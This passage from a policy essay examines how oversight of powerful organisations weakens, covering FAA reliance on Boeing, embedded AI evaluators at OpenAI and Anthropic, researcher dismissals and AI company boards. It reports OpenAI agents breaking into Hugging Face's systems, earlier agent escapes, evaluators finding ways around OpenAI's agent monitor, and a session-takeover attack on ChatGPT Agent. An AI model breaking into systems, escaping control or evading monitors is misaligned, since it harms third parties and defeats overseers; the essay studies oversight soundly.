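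The expiry date, like control over money, lets Congress stop the programme by not acting. The agencies therefore need a majority to renew it, and legislators can demand better oversight in return for their votes.

### AI models that companies use only internally

A company can use a model internally for months before releasing it, or never release it at all. System cards usually come out with the release, so a model that stays inside the company may have no published account. Some of the risks, however, arise before release. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, points out that someone could steal an internally deployed model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), or that its developers could misuse it. A very capable model might also escape human control before its training is finished.

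California's SB 53 partly addresses this. Large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they set and report to the office in writing. These summaries are exempt from public records requests. Like the surveillance court, the state receives regular reports that operators write about themselves, and it has little means of checking them.

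A company's definitions could create the same kind of gap as "archived data" did. If a company promises to test models before every internal deployment, its managers might decide, perhaps sincerely, that letting 500 engineers use a model is "research" and that deployment starts only when the sales staff get access. Staff could follow this reading for years if no outsider knew that the engineers were using the model.

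Companies have legitimate reasons to say little. A detailed account of an unreleased model could help competitors, or help thieves choose what to steal. AI companies are probably less closed than the NSA, because employees often move between them and SB 53 protects some people who report serious dangers. But an employee can only report a departure from the rules if she knows the rules and can see enough of the work to notice it.

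### What a supplier can check on classified networks

When a government uses a commercial model on a classified network, the government is the operator, but the AI company may have written the rules. In February 2026, Anthropic and the Pentagon publicly disputed such rules for Anthropic's model Claude, which the military was already using on classified networks. Anthropic insisted on excluding two uses, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon demanded to use the model for all lawful purposes. After Anthropic refused, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a "supply chain risk", and Anthropic challenged the designation in court.

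The Pentagon argued that elected governments, not companies, should decide how to conduct military operations, and that the law already limits what the military may do. It denied any interest in the two uses. Its argument has force because a commander can't safely depend on a tool whose supplier may object during an operation, and a company's executives aren't accountable to voters for the country's defence.

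Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, answered that today's models were too unreliable to control weapons without a person, and that the law on surveillance had not kept up with AI. The government can buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could assemble them into profiles of millions of people. Common Dreams' *As Key Democrats Betray Party and US Public, Coalition Says Don't Renew* quotes a later letter from more than two dozen advocacy groups, which warned that AI makes it "cheaper and easier than ever" to analyse such data.

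Compliance would be hard to check under either side's preferred wording. "All lawful purposes" means whatever government lawyers think is lawful, and in a classified programme they may be the only ones who know how they interpret the law. A ban on mass surveillance is more specific, but somebody must still decide how many people count as "mass", and somebody must see what users are doing.

How much the supplier can see depends largely on who runs the model. If the government runs a copy on closed servers, the supplier may see nothing. If the supplier runs the model for the government, employees with clearances might see some requests. OpenAI, which reached an agreement with the Pentagon during the dispute, said it would provide its models only through the cloud, keep control of its safety filters and involve its cleared staff. Even then, a cleared employee may not know why an analyst wants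 10,000 location records summarised, and if she suspects a violation, she can't describe it to the public. Training a model to refuse certain requests doesn't require anyone to watch, but the model has even less information about the purpose of a request than the employee does.

### Proposals for a single state-run project

These problems would be more serious if a government took over development of the most capable AI and ran it as one secret project. Hastings-Woodhouse asks which safeguards the United States would need if it ran such a project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at all intellectual work. She doesn't recommend doing so. The table lists her seven safeguards, and the last column adds what outsiders would have to see to know whether each was working.

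| Safeguard | What the project would do | What outsiders would have to see |
|---|---|---|
| Information escalation | Staff report dangerous abilities to leaders and can dissent through a protected channel | Warnings that the leaders ignored |
| Pause protocols | Development stops above set levels of risk | The levels, and test results that exceed them |
| Board oversight | Experts with authority from Congress approve or block major steps | The board's decisions, and whether staff obeyed them |
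| Audit and risk monitoring | Separate teams examine safety work and estimate the chance of catastrophe | Findings that the leaders rejected |
| Geopolitics division | Analysts follow rival countries and plan for crises | Very little, since this work needs secrecy |
| Verification project | Engineers develop ways to check that countries obey AI agreements | Enough for foreign governments to trust the checks |
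| Automated research plan | The board limits what AI systems may do in research | The limits, and whether staff keep to them |

Several of these safeguards could do some good in complete secrecy. Hastings-Woodhouse bases her proposal for urgent warnings on CRITIC, a system that American agencies have used since 1959 to send critical intelligence to the president and other senior officials. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time such messages took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. A similar channel would help leaders who want to hear about a dangerous AI model, but not if they carried on despite the warning.

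In that case someone outside the chain of command has to find out. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a dissent channel that resolves disputes as well as recording them, a surrogate to represent objectors so that they can stay anonymous, and legal protection for whistleblowers. The board is the strongest of her checks, because Congress would give it legal power to block the training of a new model. But the surveillance court also had legal power over the phone records programme, and for more than two years it renewed its approval on the basis of false descriptions. A board that relied on the project's own staff for information could make the same mistake.

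Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) argues that merging rival projects would remove competitors with both the expertise and the incentive to expose one another's malpractice. A government could write checks and balances into a single project, but it could go back on them more easily because they would be a matter of policy rather than competitive survival. Forethought tentatively concludes that centralising would probably do more harm than good because it concentrates power, but stresses how uncertain this is.

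The main argument for a single project is security. If a hostile state stole the weights of a very dangerous model, careful oversight at home would do little to stop its misuse. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a finding by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, that companies may be unable to keep out well-resourced states without government help. A single project would have fewer security systems to defend and more money to do so. Forethought accepts this, but adds that one project might attract earlier and more serious attacks, and that the government could instead provide or require strong security at several companies.

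The weights and the details of dangerous tests need the most protection, but a project could publish its risk thresholds, the number of times its board refused a request and its lawyers' reading of the main rules, with technical details removed. Even this would tell rivals something about its progress, and some legal readings would reveal what the project does. When a reading is too revealing to publish, the government could give security clearances to inspectors who don't report to the project's leaders and let them examine the systems directly. In the phone records case, lawyers from another department found the problem at a single briefing.

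## Dependence: overseers who rely on the overseen for access and expertise

An inspector who can examine a system directly may still need the operator's engineers to explain it. She may also need the operator's permission to enter, and sometimes the operator pays her. This dependence gives her reasons to accept the operator's explanations and avoid conflict. American aviation is a useful case for judging how much this matters, because the regulator has long relied on aircraft makers' own staff and investigators have examined the results closely.

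### Boeing employees who acted for the regulator

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve the design of a new airliner before it can carry passengers, and each new aircraft needs its own certificate. Federal law lets the FAA delegate much of this work. For decades it appointed individual engineers at aircraft makers, who were paid by the company but answered to FAA specialists when they checked designs for the agency. A 2005 FAA rule introduced Organization Designation Authorization, under which the agency authorises a whole company. The company then picks the employees who act for the FAA, and they report to company managers. Boeing has had this authorisation since 2009. About 1,500 of its employees came to work under it, and fewer than 50 FAA staff supervised them.

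The FAA delegated more of the 737 MAX's certification to Boeing as work went on. According to a 2020 timeline by the Transportation Department's inspector general, the FAA had delegated 28 of 87 certification plans early in the programme and 79 of 91 by November 2016. The new aircraft's MCAS software could push the nose down without pilot input and relied on one sensor at a time. False sensor readings triggered it on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, and 346 people died.

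In September 2020, the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure published the results of its inquiry into the Boeing 737 MAX. In a 2012 simulator session, a Boeing test pilot had taken more than 10 seconds to respond when the plane's MCAS flight-control software activated wrongly, and he judged the outcome catastrophic. FAA guidance assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. Several Boeing employees who acted for the FAA knew about the test, but the committee found no sign that any of them had told the agency. In a 2016 internal Boeing survey, 39% of respondents in this role said they perceived undue pressure. The committee also found that FAA managers had sometimes overruled their own specialists after Boeing objected.

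The FAA depended on Boeing for basic facts as well. The FAA group that decides how much training pilots need approved the manuals believing that MCAS worked only in unusual high-speed manoeuvres, but Boeing had extended it to low speeds in 2016. In a January 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the group. A jury later acquitted one of them.

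Little of this meets the strict definition of drift. The FAA chose to delegate a growing share of the work, and it was entitled to do so. Boeing and the FAA both maintained that the aircraft had complied with the regulations, which the committee took as evidence that the regulations were at fault. The employees who kept quiet about the simulator test did fall short of the arrangement, since they were supposed to represent the FAA. But nobody has shown that people in this role spoke up more in 2009 than in 2012, so their silence may have been under-implementation from the start. The overruling of the specialists looks more like capture.

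The FAA then took back some of the work and later returned part of it, each time by an open decision. In November 2019 it stopped letting Boeing issue the final certificate for each new 737 MAX, and in 2022 it did the same for the 787 after production defects. A December 2020 law required the FAA to approve each employee who acts for it, and created penalties for managers who interfere with those employees. In September 2025 the FAA let Boeing issue certificates for some 737 MAX and 787 aircraft again, with the company and the agency alternating weeks.

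There are strong arguments for delegating routine checks. Daniel Elwell, the FAA's acting head, told the Senate in 2019 that doing all the work in-house would take about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion. A company's engineers also know its design better than a newly hired official could. The safety record was very good too. Between the Colgan Air crash of February 2009 and the second MAX crash, accidents on US airlines killed one passenger. When the FAA returned some of the certificates in 2025, it argued that its inspectors could spend the time they saved watching production, where defects begin. The arguments are weaker for a new system like MCAS, where the regulator doesn't yet know what to ask.

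### Outside inquiries at OpenAI before September 2026

The FAA could withdraw the powers it had delegated to Boeing because the law gave those powers to the FAA. Evaluators of AI models have no such powers. They need a company's permission to start and its help once they have access.

The terms of access have varied a lot. METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol in June under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve what METR published. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), published a month earlier, was a pilot study of AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. There, METR could at least assure readers that none of the companies had removed anything important to its conclusions, except where the report noted it.

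The best-known inquiry followed an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI asked two safety non-profits, METR and Redwood Research, to analyse what had happened. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, state that they worked at OpenAI's offices for six days in total. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, reports in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) that OpenAI had planned for two days and invited them back twice. The team had so much material that it gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which it considered far less reliable than human researchers.

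OpenAI also limited the period Wijk and colleagues were to examine. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to cover only 7 to 13 July, though they give the dates in scope as 26 June to 13 July. They write that, apart from the cases they note, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions.

Soon after the incident, METR had called for independent researchers to lead the investigation or review it in depth, with permission to run the models involved and analyse their training data, as The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* describes. Three people can't do much of that in six days. They still produced a 91-page report, and OpenAI let them return when their first set of data turned out to be inadequate. The short visit gives more reason to doubt that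 the report is complete than to doubt its findings.

METR and Redwood also tried a longer visit that summer. From 21 July to 11 August, one researcher from each organisation tested the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents. They saw internal code and documents and could talk to some technical staff, but OpenAI had them accompanied on site and gave them devices that never left the building. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, a Reuters story from October, reports that OpenAI received a 61-page account and the public received a broad summary. OpenAI could remove sensitive information from the summary, and this time the evaluators could not independently disclose what it had removed. They had agreed to these terms and said they expected more openness in future.

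### The pledges and the Accenture agreement

On 12 September Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay arguing that AI companies should improve their models more slowly. He promised that independent evaluators would work inside Anthropic. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the same day that his company would do the same and give evaluators "employee-like access".

Six days later Anthropic announced its agreement with Accenture, which would test models and safeguards through its AI business, Faculty. Each company expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Anthropic wrote that the evaluators would have access "comparable to an employee's" and could speak directly to staff and check whether the company was keeping its safety commitments. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* reports that Anthropic also conceded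 the details were "still being worked out".

In a public letter the same day, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, called for embedded evaluators to be "meaningfully independent". The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* quotes the letter's three minimum conditions: no leading AI company should own or govern the evaluator, the evaluator should have no other significant commercial business with such companies, and no payment should depend on what it finds.

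Accenture appears to fail the second condition. In December 2025, Accenture and Anthropic announced a joint business group and plans to train about 30,000 Accenture staff on Claude. Accenture also expected its work with AI partners such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Palantir to more than double in a year, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic To Embed Accenture Evaluators To Test AI Safety*. An Accenture evaluator who finds a serious fault in Claude may be criticising a product that thousands of her colleagues sell. She won't necessarily hide it, and a large firm has its own reputation to protect, but the researchers' condition is meant for this situation.

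Anthropic also pays Accenture directly. The letter doesn't rule this out, since it objects only to payment that depends on the findings. Anthropic explained that the work was urgent and said that long-term funding should come from pooled or government sources.

METR takes no money from AI companies or their executives. It doesn't seem short of funds, since it reports raising commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August. Critics such as David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, have still questioned its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. The companies give METR access to models and free tokens, the units in which they meter use, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. METR uses the access and tokens for its research and evaluations. A company that disliked a report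 could withdraw them, so donations don't remove METR's dependence on the companies it evaluates.

### The dismissal of three OpenAI researchers

Around the beginning of October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers: Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for the Hugging Face inquiry. He wrote that the company told him it was firing him because of how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added. Balesni wrote that OpenAI had told him he spoke too much with outside safety organisations. He took this to suggest that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reproduces much of what they wrote.

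Korbak believes OpenAI really fired him because he had warned for months that it was becoming harder to monitor what AI agents think. In a joint letter to OpenAI's safety bodies, the three fired researchers asked the company to preserve the ability to monitor agents' thinking and to keep its promise about outside evaluators. The letter also said Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it, according to Global News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

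OpenAI rejected this account on 9 October. It said an investigation had found that the researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the breach of trust went beyond what their letter described. The company denied firing them for raising safety concerns and said it had never fired anyone for that. It declined to give details because it generally keeps employment matters private. In the same statement, quoted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, it said it was finalising contracts with outside assessors and that many of its researchers already worked well with such groups.

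Outsiders can't tell who is right, because OpenAI has not published the evidence and the researchers say they never received it. Both accounts could be partly true, if Korbak broke a rule on confidential information while doing work his managers had assigned to him. The effect on other employees may matter more for oversight than the motive for the dismissals. Evaluators learn a lot from staff who know where the problems are. An OpenAI employee who can't tell which conversations with METR are allowed will probably say less, even if OpenAI had good reason to dismiss the researchers.

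### OpenAI's agreements of November 2026

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research tests whether models deceive their developers, Transluce examines how companies test their models, and Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it computes an answer. OpenAI said that assessors would see some of the same resources as its own researchers, including source code, training data and monitoring systems. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI linked the agreements to its commitments under the White House accord.

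Zvi Mowshowitz, who quotes the announcements at length in his newsletter thezvi, notes that OpenAI didn't mention Altman's pledge. He welcomes the agreements but thinks they fall well short of the pledge.

The four differ in duration. Apollo is sending six people for four months, while Transluce has six weeks, with a further assessment of about eight weeks intended for early 2027. If all six Apollo staff work full time, they will spend a combined total of about 500 working days at OpenAI. The three investigators in the Hugging Face case spent a combined total of at most 18 days there. By that measure the new arrangement is a large improvement, although "employee-like" suggests no end date, and Balesni understood Altman to have promised continued access.

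OpenAI and the assessors agreed the scope in advance. Apollo will examine four claims, including that training did not reward models for working against their developers and that OpenAI would be able to detect the reasoning behind such behaviour. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model tries tasks and learns from rewards. METR chooses its own priorities within that run, but OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the scope was narrower than METR had proposed. METR and OpenAI have agreed in principle on a broader assessment of OpenAI's monitoring. Transluce will check the quality of OpenAI's own tests. Goodfire's main audience is OpenAI's researchers, so its work may resemble consulting more than oversight.

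Mowshowitz points out that no assessor is assigned to check whether OpenAI follows its own safety policies. This is the most important omission for detecting drift. An assessor could work inside the company for four months, confirm all four claims about its models, and never learn that staff had stopped running a test that the safety framework requires.

Staff contact is limited to people OpenAI has approved. If anyone else approaches Apollo's team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before they have a substantive conversation. An engineer with a concern who isn't on the list would probably have to let her employer know she wants to talk, which is a lot to ask a few weeks after the dismissals. OpenAI says assessors can ask to speak to more people. Assessors also have no access to the company's internal Slack messages. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that employees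 help outsiders find their blind spots (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*).

Apollo's terms for redaction and publication are the most detailed. It will publish two reports, covering what it could not assess as well as what it found. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions, but it may not request a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the removals affect its conclusions, which METR and Redwood could not do after their summer visit.

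A stricter rule applies to what employees tell Apollo. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitoring system was off for a week. Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo finds independent proof, such as a log file. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. Readers would then know that something was missing, but not what. The rule protects OpenAI from gossip and misunderstandings, but also gives the company considerable control over the most useful kind of evidence. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

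METR's refusal to take company money applies to OpenAI too. Goodfire has had a closer commercial relationship with OpenAI. The Information reported that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion before Goodfire declined. The researchers' letter would not exclude Goodfire on that ground, because OpenAI doesn't own it.

OpenAI told its critics that embedded evaluation has no standards yet. A spokesperson, Gaby Raila, told NPR that the company expects "to deepen these relationships over time" and to share what it learns. OpenAI has understandable reasons to start cautiously. AI companies worry that evaluators could carry secrets to rivals, and METR also works inside Anthropic. METR also disclosed two security incidents in 2026, although it believes the attackers reached no sensitive information. But the same problems existed two months earlier, when Altman promised employee-like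 access, so they don't explain why he promised it.

### Anthropic's terms and what its evaluators have done

Anthropic published fuller terms on 15 October, when it gave six METR employees laptops, office space and access to internal tools. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* describes the access as broadly comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. METR may publish its assessments without prior approval. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which summarises a TechCrunch report, adds that Anthropic encourages staff to share information with the METR team as they would with colleagues working on similar risks.

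| Term | What "employee-like access" suggests | OpenAI, November | Anthropic for METR, October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | Continuing | Four months for Apollo, six weeks for Transluce | No fixed term reported |
| Scope | Whatever the work requires | Questions agreed with each assessor | Risks, incidents and safety practices |
| Staff contact | Any colleague | Approved staff, others through OpenAI | Staff encouraged to talk freely |
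| Internal messages | Yes | No Slack | Tools similar to those of risk teams |
| Redaction | Not settled by the phrase | Confidential information, including evidence | Narrow categories, such as customer data |
| Publication | Not settled by the phrase | Apollo needs confirmation for what staff say; Transluce can't report on internal-only models | No prior approval |
| Funding | Not settled by the phrase | METR accepts no payment | METR uses its own money |

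On paper, METR's terms at Anthropic are better in almost every row, but they apply only to METR. Anthropic has three levels of outside evaluator, and organisations at the lowest level, such as SecureBio, still need Anthropic's permission to publish. In October METR was the only one at the highest level, which implies that Accenture did not yet have the access that Anthropic had described in September.

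Anthropic compared the arrangement to banking, where regulators keep permanent inspectors inside the largest banks. The comparison fits for daily access but not for power, because a bank can't remove its examiners, while Anthropic invited METR in and has made no binding rule against withdrawing the invitation.

METR has published a good deal about Anthropic since September, but little of it tests the new terms. It released an evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 in September and reviews of two parts of Anthropic's August risk report in October and November. On 5 November it published an investigation of how fast Anthropic's models are improving, based on internal data and interviews between 12 August and 29 October. METR estimated that progress on well-specified tasks was about twice as fast as it had been between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed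 most of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research.

This result was inconvenient for a company that was preparing to sell shares to the public while its chief executive called for slower progress. METR published it anyway, so dependence on Anthropic for data did not keep it from reporting bad news. But according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and METR stated that the company had removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful for its conclusions. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement more than METR would like.

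Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted the criticism in part. "We redacted a lot," he wrote, and he agreed that this makes METR's work harder to check. He explained that the redacted details were commercially sensitive and might show other companies how to speed up too, which would increase the danger METR was worried about. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) also quotes him as saying that this project began well before the embedded evaluations and is separate from them.

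The removals therefore don't breach the October terms. Those terms let Anthropic remove categories of information that include customer data, legally privileged information and some details of model architecture, but information about what makes research faster doesn't obviously belong to any of these. If METR's embedded team reaches a similar conclusion next year, Anthropic will have to publish the evidence, stretch a category, or openly add a new one. The public would probably hear about a dispute, because METR is allowed to describe what kind of information Anthropic removed and say whether it thinks the removal was justified.

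### Whether the pledge drifted

OpenAI provided less access in November than it had promised in September. This fails the tests for drift because assessors had narrower access from the first day, so there was never a practice of employee-like access to drift from. If we treat Altman's statement as the text, this is under-implementation. If we treat the November agreements as the text, OpenAI replaced a vague promise with more precise but weaker terms, which it was entitled to do, and nobody has yet had time to drift from them.

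OpenAI narrowed its pledge when it turned it into contracts. Korbak thinks the company wants to "quietly walk back" what he calls an awkward overpromise. A more charitable reading is that Altman answered Amodei within a day, before lawyers and security staff had worked out what such access would involve, and that the first agreements are a pilot. Balesni's account fits either reading. He wrote that the week he left, he saw outside auditors negotiating over small improvements in access and asked colleagues why they needed to negotiate at all.

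The next few months should help distinguish the two. OpenAI has said it intends to give Transluce broader access in early 2027 and to let METR do a second assessment. The November terms will look like a first step if OpenAI does both and also opens its internal messages, but Korbak will look right if the follow-up work never happens.

Drift could still begin under these agreements. For example, OpenAI might approve Apollo's interview requests within two days in December but take three weeks by March, with no change to the contract. An assessor with only four months could lose much of its time to such delays. Someone would have to record how long each request took to show that approvals had slowed.

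Anthropic's case has been different so far. Its October terms for METR are close to what it promised in September, and METR has staff on site. Anthropic has announced a large budget and general aims for Accenture, but Accenture's terms are less clear than METR's. As with OpenAI, it is too early for drift in the strict sense.

### Whether companies act on what evaluators find

Good access achieves little if the company ignores the results. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026, is the most systematic study of whether companies respond. Stephen Casper and three co-authors collected 1,120 findings from 449 reports by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations between March 2023 and August 2026. They classified 211 as adverse findings, about an identifiable model or developer, of something that might be a credible danger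 by the companies' own published standards. For 154 (86%) of the 179 that met their criteria for significant risk, the company had not publicly documented a specific and proportionate response.

The 86% figure suggests that the public can't check what companies do with outside findings, but it doesn't show that companies ignored those warnings. A response counted only if the company described a specific measure, such as a new safeguard or a change to the model, and explicitly credited the finding. A fault that a company quietly fixed the next day would still count among the 154. Companies may also have reason to keep quiet about a security flaw while others could still exploit it.

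Companies do sometimes respond publicly to outside findings. In July 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found two flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, which together with another technique let an attacker take over a user's session about half the time. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes the attack as an example of outside work that improved the company's security. Anthropic was also ready to revise its February 2026 risk report after outside criticism. METR (2026) wrote in May that it expected the public version to change in the ways its updated review anticipated. A company or its evaluator chose to publicise both examples, so they can't show how often companies respond this way.

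An overseen company's response to a reported flaw may also not fix it. After METR and Redwood found ways around OpenAI's monitoring system in the summer of 2026, OpenAI told them that it had patched every flaw that affected its safeguards in use. The two organisations had not verified this when they published their summary in October. They would need another invitation from OpenAI to check, whereas the FAA, though it relied on Boeing, could keep inspecting each new 737 MAX itself until it was satisfied.

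## Concentrated control: boards, trusts and commissions that can be replaced

An overseer with full access and her own funding can still lose her power if the people she oversees can remove her. Suppose a five-member panel supervises a city benefits office's fraud software. The panel can switch the software off, but it needs three members to decide anything. A director who wants to keep the software running can do so without changing the panel's rules. If he appoints its members, he can replace those who vote against him, or leave three seats vacant so that the panel has too few members to act. He could also lay off everyone who knows how to process claims by hand. Switching the software off would then stop every payment in the city, so the panel would hardly ever dare to do it, even though it still had the authority.

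Panel members who expect to lose their seats over a decision will probably avoid making it. A panel that never switches the software off may be satisfied with it or afraid to act, and its voting record looks the same either way.

### The dismissal and return of Sam Altman

OpenAI's board had very broad powers until 2025. It governed a non-profit that controlled the for-profit subsidiaries that raised money from investors. It could dismiss the chief executive, and its legal duty was to the non-profit's charitable purpose. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a chapter published by the *Harvard Law Review* in 2025, notes that investors had agreed to cap their profits at up to 100 times their investment. OpenAI advised them to view their investment "in the spirit of a donation".

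On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. About 700 of the company's 770 employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft (Fried and Reiter, *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, 2026). Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor and its supplier of computing power, had promised jobs to all of them. Altman returned within days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board. The law firm WilmerHale later reviewed the episode and found that the board had acted within its broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct had not required his dismissal.

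The board still had its legal power, but when the directors used it, they found that they might have no company left to govern. This wasn't drift in the strict sense, since the board was entitled to reverse its own decision and the rules on dismissal stayed the same. But any later OpenAI board will know what happened and may be more reluctant to use the same power.

### The argument for "amoral drift"

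The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales introduced the term *amoral drift* in 2017 for the tendency of public companies to give up social commitments under market pressure. Suppose a company's shares trade at $100, and a bidder offers $110 because it plans to save money by dumping waste in a river. A shareholder with 50 shares might give up $500 to save the river if the decision were hers. But there are millions of other shares, so her refusal would almost certainly change nothing, and she sells. If most shareholders do the same, the bid succeeds. Managers who fear such a bid may start dumping waste themselves to keep their jobs. Boards may also allow the dumping without the threat of a bid, because many believe the law obliges them to maximise profit.

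Hart and Zingales suggested taking power away from ordinary shareholders, for instance through shares with unequal votes or a board like that of a charitable foundation. OpenAI and Anthropic both did something similar. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* argues that this protected them from the wrong people, in roughly these steps:

1. A private AI company has few scattered shareholders, so a hostile takeover is not its main danger.
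2. It depends on skilled staff and computing power, both of which are scarce.
3. It can't afford to pay for all of this in cash, so it pays partly in shares.
4. Staff and suppliers with shares want high profits, as investors do, but they can also cripple the company by withdrawing their work or their servers.
5. A board that is insulated only from investors has no defence against them, so the company still moves towards maximising profit.

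The chapter calls these people and firms "superstakeholders". Ordinary employees have some reason to favour caution, because a risky strategy could put them out of work. Shares worth millions can outweigh that worry, especially for AI researchers, who could find another job within days. A share sale that closed in February 2024 valued OpenAI at $80 billion, up from $29 billion a year earlier. After Altman's dismissal, some outside investors had considered valuing the shares at zero. Altman once told an interviewer that OpenAI's work would stop if Microsoft cut off its servers.

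The chapter presents its explanation of what drove events at OpenAI as speculation. Employees may have supported Altman because they trusted him, or because the board had explained so little. They also had a financial reason to want him back, so the episode can't show whether loyalty or money mattered more. It does show that staff and a supplier together could defeat a board that had no shareholders to answer to.

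The chapter considers paying staff more shares if the company avoids accidents over, say, three years. But somebody would have to measure safety, and a board that had drifted would be a poor choice. Some harms might appear long after the shares had been paid out. Another idea is a bond that the company need not repay if it keeps to its mission. This would raise cash to pay people without giving them shares, but few investors may want to buy one. The chapter concludes that people who believe AI is a serious threat shouldn't leave the problem to companies.

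"Amoral drift" covers more than practice departing from a written text, because a company can move towards profit by amending its charter as well as by ignoring it. OpenAI openly amended its structure in 2025.

### OpenAI's two boards since 2025

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. The attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed this after securing 20 concessions. Not For Private Gain (2026), a review by two advocacy groups that had criticised the restructuring, examines each one.

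Several of the written terms are strong. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints all of the company's directors and can remove them. On safety and security matters, those directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require the company to reduce a risk or halt a model's release itself.

However, every foundation director except Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, also sits on the company's board. The shared directors include Altman, chairman Bret Taylor, David Vélez and Robin Vince. Vélez and Vince joined in July 2026 and run companies that are OpenAI customers. To replace the company's board, a majority of the foundation's directors would have to remove themselves from it. The agreements partly address this by requiring a second director who sits only on the foundation's board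 within a year of the restructuring. OpenAI had not named one by September 2026, about a month before the deadline.

The best evidence that the committee uses its power is Kolter's sworn testimony in May 2026, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI. Kolter said the committee had twice formally requested that a model be delayed, that its requests for more information had delayed others, and that nobody had pushed back. The committee therefore has some practical effect, but OpenAI hasn't published which models were involved or how long the delays lasted. A short delay also harms employees and investors much less than losing the chief executive would, so these cases don't show what would happen if the committee blocked an important release for a year.

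The committee may also lack the means to find problems. Its members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public sign of dedicated staff to help them oversee the company. At the same trial, Taylor described the foundation as a "grantmaking organization" and the company as the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". The foundation may have staff or advisers whom outsiders don't know about. It is also not public whether anyone had told the committee about earlier escapes by OpenAI's agents before the agents attacked Hugging Face in July.

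OpenAI also has not explained what counts as a "safety and security" matter, or published the contract that gives the committee its right of approval. If managers decide what falls in that category, they could keep a decision away from the committee by calling it commercial, much as the NSA avoided a safeguard by the way it interpreted "archived data". There is no evidence that they have done this, but outsiders would have trouble finding out.

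### The powers of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, but it gave people outside the company the power to choose directors. According to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the five trustees exercise this power through a special class of stock, Class T. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains that the trust can't dismiss Dario Amodei directly and would have to elect directors willing to do so.

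Anthropic phased in this power. Under its 2024 charter, the trust would elect three of five directors from May 2027, or eight months after the company had raised $6 billion if that came first. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* calculated that the trust would gain this right by 2025 at the latest. The trust chose its first director, Jay Kreps, in May 2024, and Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings in May 2025. For a time, it seems to have had the right to elect a majority without using it. The trustees may have wanted to find the right person, but the trust had less influence over the board while a seat was empty.

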